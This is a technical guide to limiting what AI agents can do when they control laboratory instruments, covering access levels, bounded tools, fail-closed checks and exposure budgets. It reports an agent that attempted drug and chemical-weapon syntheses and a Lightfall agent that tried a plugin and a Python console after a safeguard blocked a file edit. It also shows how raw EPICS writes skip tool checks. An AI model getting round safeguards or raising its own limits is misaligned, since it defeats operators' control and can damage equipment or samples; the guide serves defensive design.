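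The physical set-up also limited what Coscientist could do. The robot could use only the solutions on its deck, and people carried the plates by hand, although they made none of the decisions. The model's refusals were a weaker limit. In the 2023 preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes gave the agent 11 prompts about illicit drugs and chemical weapons. In four cases it worked out a synthesis and tried to look up how to carry it out. The team performed none of these syntheses.

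The later paper also includes a task with a much smaller action space. The model chose reaction conditions from two existing datasets and received the recorded yield for each choice. Its 20 turns covered 5.2% of the first dataset, which had about 385 combinations, and 6.9% of the second, which had about 290. On the first dataset, GPT-4 found better yields than a standard Bayesian optimisation method. The worst the model could do was pick a reaction with a poor yield or send a message that the software couldn't parse.

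### Four levels of access

Those two tasks lie at opposite ends of a range. The table divides it into four levels, which a single system can mix.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can go wrong | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free code | Write and run any program the control software accepts | Anything the layers below permit, including sequences nobody has considered | None, until someone adds checks |
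| Commands for single devices | Read or set one device at a time, in any order | Valid commands in a harmful order or with long gaps between them | No fast or closely timed sequences |
| High-level procedures with bounded parameters | Choose a tested routine and fill in values such as position and exposure | Wrong routine, wrong sample, or a poor value within the allowed range | A new kind of task has to wait for a developer |
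| Fixed workflow | Choose from set options or answer a question at set points | A poor choice, or a workflow that carries on in conditions its author did not foresee | The agent cannot change the steps |

A laboratory can let an agent write unrestricted code and check each program before it runs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, did this for an ion trap, which holds charged atoms in electric fields. Their agent wrote a full set of calibration routines. For each program, a simulator lists every hardware operation, and a filter compares them with limits for each device.

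The simulator follows only one path through a program. Its simulated light detector always counts zero photons, so the simulator never reaches commands that depend on a different count. A program with twenty yes-or-no measurements in a row could have 2²⁰, or about a million, paths. The filter therefore rejects programs that it recognises as branching on a measurement, which rules out experiments that react to a result during the run. The filter may miss a branch written indirectly, and it doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense.

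Some systems combine code the agent writes with fixed routines. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026) describes an agent whose Bash and Python tools can access instruments, scripts and configuration files, while fixed programs run the experiments. An agent that can edit a configuration file can also change any limit in it, so it matters where the limits are stored.

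BAIT MCP, the Advanced Photon Source tool server, offers commands for single devices, such as `set_device`, which changes a value immediately. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) give their agent similar access to a microscope that images surfaces with a very sharp tip. The agent can read a value, set it, ramp it gradually or start a named action, but only for items on a list that the operator has written. In one run, the agent was supposed to reshape the tip by shaking it against the surface, and it used a ramp to reach the shaking amplitude. Both the ramp and the amplitude were allowed, but ramping made each shake far longer than the agent had planned, and the operator had to correct it.

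Fixed workflows leave the fewest decisions to the model. In *NIMO Controller* (2026), a system for automated laboratories, the user uploads a table of candidate experimental conditions before planning begins. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose workflows range from those the agent directs throughout to fixed programs that query a model at particular points. Such a program might use the model only to check whether an image is in focus.

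Cheng and colleagues argue that a fixed script is not enough for their task because nobody can predict what an action will do to the tip. Their agent applied two identical pulses, each of 5 volts for one millisecond. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. A workflow can handle this if it includes a step that inspects the result and chooses what to do next, but its author has to anticipate the possible results.

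### One tool for a whole measurement

For most beamline work, Du and colleagues recommend high-level procedures. If an agent only needs images at certain locations, they advise offering one `acquire_image` tool that accepts the locations and scan steps, so the agent does not need separate motor, shutter and detector calls.

Using `acquire_image` avoids the earlier mishap with the protein crystal. Ordinary code inside it can wait for the stage to stop, open the shutter, time the exposure and close the shutter even if the detector fails. The agent can't leave the shutter open between calls because it has no call that only opens it.

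The combined tool is safer because each call begins and ends with the shutter closed, so the agent never has control while the instrument is in a hazardous intermediate state. It does not necessarily accept fewer calls. With 51 positions and ten exposure times, it accepts 510 different calls, compared with 56 in the earlier example.

There is some evidence that models get the order of separate calls wrong. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026), a small open model passed between 12 and 15 of 15 tests with a simulated electron microscope, depending on the run, and the failures came from steps in the wrong order. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often, but with a tool that combines the calls, the order doesn't depend on the model.

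The tool set for the 26-ID nanoprobe at the Advanced Photon Source follows the same approach:

- `acquire_coarse_scan` and `acquire_fine_scan` scan the sample at a given location.
- `segment_image` picks out features that match a prompt.
- `render_image_for_agent` converts data into an image that the model can view.
- `execute_python_code` runs Python code, for example to analyse an image.

The agent also has two "skills", written procedures that the harness loads when the agent needs them. One covers searching a sample for a feature, and the other covers focusing the zone plate, the lens that concentrates the X-rays.

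In one session, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of a diagonal boundary in an image. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated the centre as roughly x = 1000, y = −2624, and made a single `acquire_fine_scan` call. The model worked out where to scan, while previously tested code controlled the motion. This makes the agent less flexible. To focus, for example, it needs another tool that moves the zone plate.

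The accelerator group at Argonne uses the same division of work. Its agent chooses the configuration for an existing beam-measurement routine and starts it, but does not write the scan logic. The underlying platform, Osprey, also lets an agent compose control logic and write settings directly. Du and colleagues consider an existing routine more robust than this approach wherever staff have validated one.

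### Separate lists for separate agents

APEXA, an assistant for X-ray studies of crystalline materials, has 60 tools on three servers, which cover file operations, data analysis and motor control. It divides the tools among five specialist agents: Calibration, Analysis, Knowledge, Motor and Visualization. A fixed program uses keywords to send each request to one of these agents, which is given only the tools for its own job. The Motor agent, for example, has no tools that overwrite files or start long analyses.

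Giving each specialist agent its own list of tools limits the effects of a mistake. A program that routes requests by keyword might send "move the calibration files" to the Motor agent, which can't access those files. The Motor agent can still drive a stage into a detector, so its tools need the same checks as before. If one specialist can pass requests to another, the relevant action space is the union of their lists.

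Separating agents by role depends on code that removes the tools each agent should not have. Cao and colleagues' system does this in production, but it also has a debugging mode that exposes every tool to every agent. A laboratory with a similar option should check which mode is running before it connects the hardware.

Some tool filters shorten the prompt but do not restrict access. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) uses a language model to select the tools relevant to each task, because long tool lists overload the model that does the work. A differently worded request can bring back a tool that was filtered out. Osprey controls write access separately.

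### Hand-picked and generated lists

A developer can write each tool by hand or have software generate them from the installed equipment. The electron-microscope server by dos Reis and Dravid has 30 hand-written tools with bounded arguments. Each microscope declares which of 24 groups of functions it supports, and a request for anything else returns "unsupported". Lightfall generates its core tools at startup from every registered panel, device and scan plan.

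An automatically generated list of devices saves work and stays up to date. If a visiting team registers a new motor in the morning, the agent can use it that afternoon, possibly before anyone has considered what the motor could hit. If someone forgets to add a device to a hand-picked list, the agent can't use it, which is usually safer.

When software generates tools for every device, the number to review grows with the size of the installation. If it generates one read tool and one write tool for each of 200 devices, a reviewer has 400 tools to consider, and each new device adds two more that nobody has reviewed. The accelerator at Argonne has a few million control channels, and staff there check each permitted write against a list of allowed channels and their limits.

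A laboratory can also combine the two methods by generating the read tools and requiring a person to add each write. Cheng and colleagues come close to this with their four general tools and operator-written list. Their harness also blocks all changes to the instrument until the operator enables them.

Hand-picked lists of tools can become outdated as the software changes. To catch this, dos Reis and Dravid query the running server after every code change and count the tools it offers. Comparing the tools' names and argument limits as well would reveal whether a tool's permitted range had grown.

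### Actions that are not on the list

Suppose an agent has only `acquire_image` and `execute_python_code`, and its computer can reach the EPICS network. The agent can then run these two lines, which use the standard EPICS write command:

```
caput("stage.HLM", 100)
caput("stage.VAL", 30)
```

The first line raises the stage's upper soft limit to 100 mm, and the second moves the stage to 30 mm. Neither line goes through `acquire_image` or the Queue Server, so the checks in those two don't run. Unless network access controls block the writes, only the limit switches and other hardware protection remain. The tool list would show an imaging tool and an analysis tool, but the action space would include writes to every EPICS value the computer can change.

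A shell has the same effect, because it can start Python or any other program. A file editor can change a script that runs later with more access. A second network connection might reach a motor controller's web page, and a second tool server might offer the same motor under another name.

An agent may find a way around a limit without intending to evade it. In a session with Lightfall, a safeguard blocked the agent from editing a file to change a label. The agent then tried a plugin tool and a Python console, and stopped only after safeguards blocked those too. Changing the label would have been harmless, but an agent could try alternatives in the same way after a safeguard blocks a motor move.

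Du and colleagues recommend an EPICS gateway, a server between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway exposes selected values as read-only and allows writes only to the channels that a workflow needs. These limits apply whichever script or harness sends the request. They also recommend running generated code under an account with few privileges, with access only to the necessary files and network services. Staff can test these restrictions by logging in to that account and trying to reach the motor controllers.

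The gateway protects the instrument only if the agent has no other route to it. Wang and colleagues disabled shells and port forwarding on the agent's connection to their filter, which is supposed to check every call, but during the initial deployment they kept a separate path for developers that bypassed the filter. A list of the agent's actions has to include any such path while it exists.

### The case against narrow tools

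Removing a tool can also prevent the agent from fixing a problem. In the earlier example, removing the detector tool would prevent all 44 collisions in which the detector slides into the stage. But if someone had left the detector inserted, the agent could not retract it, so 22 of the stage's 51 positions would be out of reach.

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when the microscope's positioner jammed and a person had to raise its drive voltage, a control they had withheld from the agent for safety. They argue that instruments meant for agents should provide the essential controls and diagnostic readings. They add that software can expose only the sensors and motors that exist. In another run, the agent needed a fresh area of the sample, and somebody had to rotate the sample holder by hand.

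Withholding a reading from the agent is harder to justify than withholding a control. If `acquire_image` returns only "failed", the agent can't distinguish a closed safety shutter from a disconnected detector. If it also had the shutter status and the detector's error message, it could at least tell a person what to fix.

A developer can give an agent limited access to a control, rather than full access or none. For example, a recovery tool could raise the drive voltage by one step, within the range staff normally use, and then measure whether the positioner moved. Such a tool covers only the faults the developer expected, so Du and colleagues see a use for device-level access as an "escape hatch" during diagnosis and setup, when an experienced operator is more likely to be watching.

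People may also be tempted to work around narrow tools. If a scientist needs a measurement that the tools don't support and a new tool would take a month to build, giving the agent a shell is an easy fix. A laboratory that chooses narrow tools therefore needs somebody who can add new ones quickly.

### Deciding what to expose

The following procedure starts from the agent's tasks, because a list that starts from the installed devices tends to include every device.

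1. Write down the tasks that scientists will request, and describe each as a complete procedure. Make a parameter only of what they need to vary. A scientist may need to choose the exposure time, but rarely the order in which the shutter and detector operate.
2. List everything that the agent's account can reach, including files, shells, network addresses and other tool servers. Close any route that the tasks do not need.
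3. Expose readings that help to explain a failure, after checking that they really are passive. Taking a new image may look like a read, but it exposes the sample to the beam.
4. For each remaining action, consider the worst arguments in the worst state. If the harm would be serious, expose the action only if hardware prevents that harm or the tool can reliably detect the dangerous state. Otherwise leave it out, as Wang and colleagues did with the ion trap's gas doser and atom oven.
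5. Go through the faults that staff deal with regularly. For each one, make sure that the agent can either recover or leave the instrument in a safe state and tell a person what happened.
6. Repeat the review whenever someone adds a device, a tool or a network connection.

For the beamline in the examples, the result might look like this:

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, limit-switch status, cooling flow | Read-only | Reading them is harmless and helps to explain refusals |
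| Image acquisition | Expose as one bounded procedure | The code controls the order and closes the shutter |
| Closing the shutter | Expose | It ends the exposure |
| Retracting the detector | Expose as a procedure that checks for a clear path | It frees the stage after an interrupted scan |
| Direct motor moves | Leave out of routine runs | Their safety depends on the state of other devices |
| Soft limits, motor offsets and step sizes | Read-only | Changing one can make later moves unsafe |
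| Interlock status | Read-only | It explains why a shutter will not open |
| Interlock resets and bypasses | Leave out | They would let the agent weaken its own protection |
| Python for data analysis | Expose without a connection to the control network | The analysis needs files but no motors |

*From Prompts to Protocols*, a 2026 paper on a laboratory agent, describes a simpler division.

*From Prompts to Protocols* divides its more than 40 tools into two classes. Read-only tools run automatically, and tools that change something wait for the user's approval. This rule is quick to apply, but it puts closing a shutter in the same class as changing a motor's step size.

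A laboratory can open these tools to an agent in stages. For services shared across a facility, Du and colleagues suggest starting with read-only access, then letting agents propose changes for people to review, and only later letting agents carry out selected procedures. Staff can use the proposals they reject in the second stage to identify which tools need tighter bounds.

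## Writing a tool that refuses unsafe requests

Each action a laboratory exposes to an agent needs code that checks whether a particular call should be carried out. A wrapped tool puts these checks in a narrower function that hides the low-level device commands. For example, a hypothetical tool fires a laser at one spot on a sample under a microscope. The laser delivers up to 100 mW for up to 10 seconds, and more than 200 mJ damages the spot.

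### Arguments and units

The tool takes two numbers:

```
expose_laser(power_mW: number, duration_s: number)
```

The parameter names include units because a bare `duration` is ambiguous. If a model sends 5 to request a 5 ms exposure but the tool expects seconds, the sample receives five seconds of light. A range check with a 10-second limit would refuse 500, but it would miss the mistake for exposures of 1 to 10 ms, which scientists tend to choose for delicate samples.

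Neither argument has a default value, and the tool rejects unknown argument names. If `duration_s` defaulted to 1 and the server ignored unknown names, a call with `duration_ms: 5` would fire the laser for one second, 200 times longer than the agent intended.

On a Model Context Protocol server, the developer writes these rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing structured data. The model receives the schema, which helps it write valid calls, but only validation by the server stops an invalid one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires this validation.

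### Range checks and the dose

The next lines check each value and then the two together:

```
if not (1 <= power_mW <= 100):          refuse
if not (0.001 <= duration_s <= 10):     refuse
if not (power_mW * duration_s <= 200):  refuse
```

If the agent asks for 80 mW for 5 seconds, both values are within their ranges, but the energy is 80 mW × 5 s = 400 mJ, twice the 200 mJ limit. About 48% of the power-duration area that the two range checks allow is above this limit.

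JSON Schema can set a minimum and a maximum for each argument, but it cannot multiply two of them, so this check has to be in the tool's code. The developer could avoid the multiplication by capping the duration at 2 seconds, since 100 mW for 2 seconds is 200 mJ. But that cap would also refuse about 60% of safe combinations, such as 20 mW for 10 seconds.

Each line defines what the tool permits, and the tool refuses everything else. The opposite form, "if the power is above 100, refuse", would let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that some software accepts as numeric input. Every comparison with NaN is false, including the check for whether it is above 100, so the tool would not refuse it.

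The 200 mJ limit also assumes a fixed spot size. A lens that halves the diameter of the spot concentrates the same energy on a quarter of the area. The tool therefore has to confirm which lens is in place, or calculate the energy per unit area.

### Failing closed

Reading the lens position can itself fail, because a cable may be loose or the control software may be busy. A tool that fails closed refuses the action when it can't complete a check:

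```
expose_laser(power_mW, duration_s):
    try, for at most 2 seconds:
        run the checks above
        if read_lens() is not "10x": refuse
    if anything above failed or timed out: refuse

    fire_laser(power_mW, duration_s)
    return the requested values and the measured energy
```

The tool also refuses a request if the limits file is missing or the checking code crashes. The drawback is that a broken lens sensor stops all exposures, even though the right lens is probably in place. The delay is usually justified when the sample can't be replaced.

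The `fire_laser` line comes after the block of checks so that, if a check fails, the tool can correctly report that the laser did not fire. If the connection drops during `fire_laser`, the tool cannot determine whether the laser fired, and it should return "outcome unknown" so that the agent does not simply repeat the exposure. The command also sends the duration to the laser controller, whose own timer ends the exposure even if the tool server crashes.

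QLab, a trapped-ion laboratory at the University of Maryland, applies the same principle to whole scripts. A tool call reaches the hardware only with an authorisation token that matches its exact contents. A person can issue the token, or software can issue it after checking the script in a simulator, much as Wang and colleagues' filter does. If an agent obtained a token for 50 mW and then changed the call to 80 mW, the token would no longer match.

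### Refusing and clamping

Some instrument software clamps an out-of-range value, silently replacing it with the nearest permitted one. This keeps the hardware within its limits, but the agent then works from a false record of the instrument's setting.

Suppose an agent measures how brightly a sample glows at 50, 100, 150 and 200 mW, with one-second exposures. A tool that clamps power at 100 mW would deliver 50, 100, 100 and 100 mW. The last three readings would be about equal, so the agent could reasonably conclude that the sample's response levels off at 100 mW. It could not detect the error from its data. Refusing the 150 mW request requires one extra call but keeps the record correct.

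Clamping is harder still when a limit involves two arguments. If the limit is 200 mJ and the request is 80 mW for 5 seconds, the tool could halve either the power or the duration. Those are different experiments, and the tool has no basis for choosing between them.

Small adjustments are acceptable if the tool reports them. A laser that sets its power in steps of 0.5 mW can round a request for 33.3 mW to 33.5 mW, as long as the result gives both numbers. Fast feedback loops also routinely clamp their outputs, because they measure the effect and correct it within milliseconds, but an agent that reads one result every few seconds can't correct errors that quickly.

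### An error message the agent can use

For the request above, the tool might return:

```
Refused: 80 mW for 5 s is 400 mJ. The limit is 200 mJ per spot.
The laser did not fire.
At 80 mW, the longest exposure is 2.5 s.
At 5 s, the highest power is 40 mW.
Either change alters the experiment. Ask the user which to make.
```

If the message contained only "invalid argument", the agent would have to find the limit by trial and error. The last line is there because an agent given the permitted values might switch to 2.5 seconds without telling anyone. The July 2026 protocol also lets the server ask the user directly by answering a call with a request for more input, which the harness shows as a form.

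The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, from tool execution errors, such as an out-of-range value. A harness should pass tool execution errors to the model but may withhold protocol errors. If a developer reports an excessive dose as a protocol error, the model may therefore receive no explanation.

Sometimes the tool can't suggest a corrected value. If the lens sensor doesn't respond, for example, the message should tell the agent to stop and alert the operator. The agent may try again anyway, so the server must also limit how often it accepts calls, as the specification requires. The message should not include the location where the limit is stored, because an agent with access to files might treat it as a suggestion to edit the limit.

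### Checks in two existing systems

Du, Luo and colleagues describe EAA, a microscopy agent system at the Advanced Photon Source that checks arguments inside the tools that operate instruments. If a motor position or similar value is out of range, the tool returns an error to the agent, which then revises the call. Users can require human approval for any tool, and the Python and Bash tools require it by default. Tools that can access the computer's files can run in a container, which can also restrict their network access.

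EAA warns the agent when it makes calls out of order, but the agent may ignore the warning. The focusing procedure consists of a line scan, then a change to the lens position, then an image. In a demonstration, the agent triggered the warning by repeating a line scan because the first was too blurred to show a peak. A strict rule would have blocked this sensible decision. The warning suits this case because the worst result is a wasted scan, but it would be a poor way to prevent a collision or an overdose.

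The paper's three demonstrations covered focusing, searching for a feature and taking images on request, so they provide little evidence of how well the range checks work. A separate test shows a kind of error that range checks miss. Du, Luo and colleagues asked several models to read the coordinates of a marker in an image. GPT-4o was off by 32 pixels on average, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview by less than 5. Newer models may do better, but a position that is off by 32 pixels will usually still be within the permitted range.

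The electron-microscope server that dos Reis and Dravid released in July 2026 moves these checks out of the individual tools. Each of its 30 tools has an input model that lists the only arguments the tool accepts, with their types, units and permitted ranges. The server checks each call against this model before contacting the microscope software. Some rules involve several numbers. For example, the four numbers that define a region of an image must be in the right order and lie within the image.

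In a demonstration, dos Reis and Dravid told an agent to tilt the sample stage to 95 degrees. The server refused the request with the message "alpha_deg must be ≤ 80" and sent nothing to the microscope software. The agent reported the refusal and proposed an angle within the range. In the first version of the server, the checks were spread across the tools, and out-of-range values often produced obscure errors from the manufacturer's software.

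The test suite has 120 tests that don't involve a language model, and the server passed all of them:

| What the tests cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Input checks | 22 |
| Simulated microscope data | 32 |
| Passing calls to the right function | 38 |
| Long-running analysis jobs | 15 |
| Messages to the microscope software | 13 |

Another 15 tests use a language model. All of these tests ran against a simulated microscope. They show that the server refuses the calls its rules forbid, but not that the rules are right for a real microscope or that a real stage would behave as the simulator does. Dos Reis and Dravid call the result "bounded execution" rather than safety, and they list hardware interlocks, models of beam damage and operator approval as separate layers.

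Those layers matter because the permitted ranges can still allow unsafe requests. The server accepts a dwell time, the time the beam rests on each point, of up to 10,000 microseconds. At that setting, a scan of 2,048 × 2,048 points would keep the beam on the sample for 11.7 hours. A limit on dwell time alone would permit this, just as separate limits on power and duration permit the 400 mJ exposure. The tilt limit of 80 degrees is also too high for some sample holders, which hit the lens at a much smaller angle.

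### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which moves some of this work into the device's driver, the software that translates between a computer and the device. Under the standard, every driver offers the same basic "read" and "write" commands, which can, for example, get and set a temperature. Agents can find the devices on a network and control them through the Model Context Protocol, a command line or code files.

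The driver also holds facts that an agent couldn't work out from code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users provide these facts as "tags" in ordinary language, either by writing them directly or by answering an agent's questions about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

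*Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, a quantum-computing company that took part in the preview, states that the standard enforces a device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. This matters most for code files, which let an agent chain commands from several devices and run them without considering each step, because a limit in the driver still applies to every command.

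QuEra gave Anthropic's Claude control of about $700,000 of laser equipment within bounds that people had set. One task was to tune twelve settings that affect one another, so no list of separate ranges could guarantee a good combination. When a combination made the laser lose its lock on the target frequency, the system detected this and restored the previous settings. This approach works only if a bad combination does no lasting harm, so it would not work for the laser exposure in the earlier example, where the damage to the sample is irreversible.

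Limits in separate drivers can also fail to restrict the dose. If one driver sets the laser's power and another opens the shutter, neither command contains both the power and the exposure time. Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether a reference file can express a limit that involves two devices. Until that is clear, a laboratory should assume it needs a tool like `expose_laser` above the drivers.

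There is little independent evidence about the standard. In late August, the software company noze found no public specification, written security model or tests for checking that a driver complies. The preview did include one small trial at Carnegie Mellon University, in which the system blocked all six faults that researchers induced.

### Who verifies a limit

Suppose a technician tells the interviewing agent, "don't go above 50 milliwatts", meaning the laser's output, but the agent records 50 mW as the limit at the sample. If the lenses and mirrors pass 40% of the light, the laser would have to produce 125 mW for the sample to receive 50 mW, which is more than it can produce. The driver would enforce the 50 mW limit in the reference file exactly, but the limit would never block a request.

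Anthropic's announcement describes no step in which a second person checks what the user or the agent wrote. Device makers may write more of the limits in future, as *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is working with manufacturers on products that come with the standard already loaded. But a maker that knows what power will damage its laser still can't know what power will damage a particular sample. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the preview, similarly says that a machine can stay within its declared range while the agent uses up a unique sample.

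One way to contain a mistaken limit is to keep the limits from different sources separately and apply the strictest:

maximum power = min(maker's limit, laboratory's limit, experiment's limit)

If the maker allows 100 mW, the laboratory 80 mW and the experiment 20 mW, the tool permits 20 mW. If an agent mistakenly sets the experiment's limit to 200 mW, the tool refuses anything above 80 mW. An agent or a visiting user can therefore lower the limit but not raise it above the laboratory's. The tool should also refuse a request if any of the three limits is missing.

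A named person still needs to verify the laboratory's own limit. That person should record the unit, the place where the limit applies and the source of the number. They can then put a power meter where the sample would be, request a value at the limit and compare the reading with it. They can also request a slightly higher value to confirm that the tool refuses. They should repeat the test after any change to the laser, the optics or the driver.

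### SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS

Standards for connecting laboratory instruments already exist. SiLA 2 dates from 2018, and developers can use it from Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. Each SiLA 2 instrument publishes a machine-readable definition of its functions and their data types. OPC UA LADS, released in January 2024, adds a common model of laboratory devices to OPC UA, a widely used industrial standard. The model includes details such as calibration status, so a tool could refuse an exposure when its power meter's calibration has expired.

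| | Model Hardware Standard | SiLA 2 | OPC UA LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Research preview | Open standard | Open standard |
| Description of the device | Ordinary language, plus a generated file | Typed definition of each function | Typed model of the device |
| Main intended user | An AI agent | Laboratory software | Laboratory software |

A SiLA 2 definition can give a parameter a unit, a minimum and a maximum. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* summarises criticism from the developers of a competing protocol, who argue that SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits or hazard classes for each function. That seems too strong for simple limits, but fairer for hazard labels and limits that depend on several devices.

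According to Noze, the real novelty of Anthropic's standard is that its device descriptions are written for a model to read and include physical constraints. Ordinary language can explain that a protein solution foams if a robot mixes it too fast, which is awkward to express as a typed field. But a program can check a typed maximum directly, whereas somebody has to turn a sentence into a number before a program can check it. A laboratory that already uses SiLA 2 can use both by putting a wrapped tool in front of its existing commands and adding descriptions for the model there.

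### Prompts and annotations

A developer can also write "never exceed 200 mJ per spot" in the agent's prompt or the tool's description. This is worth doing because an agent given the limit will make fewer calls that the tool has to refuse. But the model may not follow the instruction, or may multiply power by time incorrectly. A tester can check whether the limit is enforced by replacing the model with a short script that requests 80 mW for 5 seconds, which is 400 mJ. The laser will still fire if the limit is written only in the prompt or the description.

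The Model Context Protocol has a more formal kind of description, called tool annotations. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning | Value if the developer omits it | Correct value for `expose_laser` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive | True | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | False |
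| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | False |

A harness can use a tool's annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The current Model Context Protocol specification requires the harness to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In a March 2026 post about annotations, the protocol's maintainers write that "they aren't enforcement" and advise developers to keep safety guarantees in deterministic controls.

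An honest mistake in the annotations can be just as harmful. Suppose a developer marks `expose_laser` as idempotent because they copied the annotations from a tool that moves a stage to an absolute position, where repeating a call is harmless. The agent requests 40 mW for 5 seconds. The laser fires, but the reply gets lost on the network. Because the tool is marked idempotent, the harness sends the call again. Each exposure is exactly 200 mJ, so the tool accepts both, and the spot receives 400 mJ.

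## Tools that keep track of the instrument's state

A stateful tool records or reads the condition of the instrument or sample and uses it to accept or refuse each call. For example, `expose_laser` could refuse the second 200 mJ exposure only if it had a record of the first.

### A budget for the whole sample

Consider a beamline tool that opens the X-ray shutter for up to 10 seconds per call. The crystal in the beam can take 60 seconds in total before radiation ruins it. An agent that wants a cleaner image may request one 5-second exposure after another. Each is half the limit, so a range check would accept a hundred of them, or 500 seconds of beam. The tool also needs a running total:

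```
expose_sample(duration_s):
    sample = read_barcode()
    if not (0.001 <= duration_s <= 10):         refuse
    if not (used[sample] + duration_s <= 60):   refuse
    used[sample] = used[sample] + duration_s
    save the new total to disk
    open the shutter for duration_s
```

| Call | Seconds already used | Total if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Accept |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Accept |
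| 12 | 55 | 60 | Accept |
| 13 | 60 | 65 | Refuse |

The tool adds each exposure to the total before it opens the shutter. If the server crashes between those two steps, the total is at most 10 seconds too high, which wastes some of the crystal's exposure budget but can't overexpose it. The tool saves the total to disk, so a restart doesn't set it back to zero. It keeps one total per crystal, so a new conversation or a second agent starts from the same figure. A barcode reader identifies the sample, because if the agent supplied the name, typing "crystal_2" instead of "crystal_02" would start a fresh 60-second budget.

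Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, used a budget like this on a real instrument in Toronto. Their agent chose which of 28 chemical reactions to analyse by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its molecules by mass. A researcher approved a limit of 20 injections. The software automatically refused 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes, including one for an injection before the researcher had enabled the agent to act. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples.

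The Toronto campaign also exposed two weaknesses. About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign's record without going through the approval process. A budget gives little protection if a program or person can change the limit without review. The budget also counted only the 20 injections made within the campaign, not the 12 made outside it. This omission does no harm if the budget exists to save time, but a budget that protects a crystal has to count every exposure, including those that staff make by hand.

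An agent's permissions can also depend on what it has read. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on rules for software agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools cannot limit the refund correctly, because the recipient and amount are unknown until the agent has read the transactions. A stateful rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. A similar rule at a beamline could allow long exposures only at positions where a quick survey scan had found a crystal.

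### Preconditions and postconditions

A running total is a state variable, a named fact about the instrument that the software tracks. A precondition is a fact that must hold before an action is allowed, and a postcondition is one that should hold once the action is complete.

A dosing device, which weighs powder into a vial behind a glass door, needs all three. A robot arm carries the vial in and out. Three yes-or-no variables describe the situation: whether the door is open, whether the arm is inside and whether the device is dosing. They give eight combinations. Four are unsafe, because the door is closed on the arm or the device is dosing with the door open. The other four form a small state machine, a diagram of the permitted states and the actions that lead from one to another:

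```
         start              open              enter
DOSING <--------- CLOSED ---------> OPEN ---------> ARM INSIDE
       --------->        <---------      <---------
         stop               close            withdraw
```

With six actions and four states, an agent could attempt 24 combinations. Six are the arrows in the diagram. Twelve have no effect, such as opening a door that is already open. The remaining six are dangerous, such as closing the door while the arm is inside. Checking arguments can't catch these six, because a command such as `close_door()` has no arguments.

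The diagram leaves out the vial. If the arm never delivered one, the device would pour powder onto its own balance. Adding a fourth yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to 16, and ten variables would give 1,024. Developers therefore usually write conditions for each action and let the software work out which states are reachable:

| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
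| Open door | Not dosing | Door open |
| Close door | Arm outside | Door closed |
| Enter | Door open | Arm inside |
| Withdraw | None | Arm outside |
| Start dosing | Door closed, arm outside, vial in place | Dosing |
| Stop dosing | None | Not dosing |

Stopping has no precondition because the tool should accept it whatever the record shows.

### How RABIT checks each command

At the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, the door of a dosing device broke because a programmer forgot the command to open it before sending in the robot arm. The laboratory also has a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a hotplate and a thermoshaker, which heats and shakes vials. Each device's firmware can enforce its own limits, such as a maximum temperature, but it has no information about the other devices. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo,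 Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks every command in the laboratory's Python scripts against rules, such as the rule that the dosing device's door must be open before the arm enters.

RABIT's algorithm has 16 lines:

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | These lines define the input, which is the laboratory's initial state, and the output, which is an alert if a rule is broken. |
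| 3 | RABIT queries every device and stores the answers as the current state. |
| 4 | A loop begins, which repeats until the system restarts. |
| 5 | RABIT intercepts the next command from the script. |
| 6–7 | If the current state does not meet the command's preconditions, RABIT raises an alert and stops the experiment. |
| 8 | RABIT tests whether the command moves a robot arm. |
| 9–10 | If it does and a simulator is available, RABIT simulates the path, and stops the experiment if the arm would hit something. |
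| 11 | RABIT uses the postconditions to work out the state that should follow. |
| 12 | The device carries out the command. |
| 13 | RABIT queries every device again. |
| 14–15 | If the actual state differs from the expected one, RABIT reports a malfunction and stops the experiment. |
| 16 | The actual state becomes the current state for the next command. |

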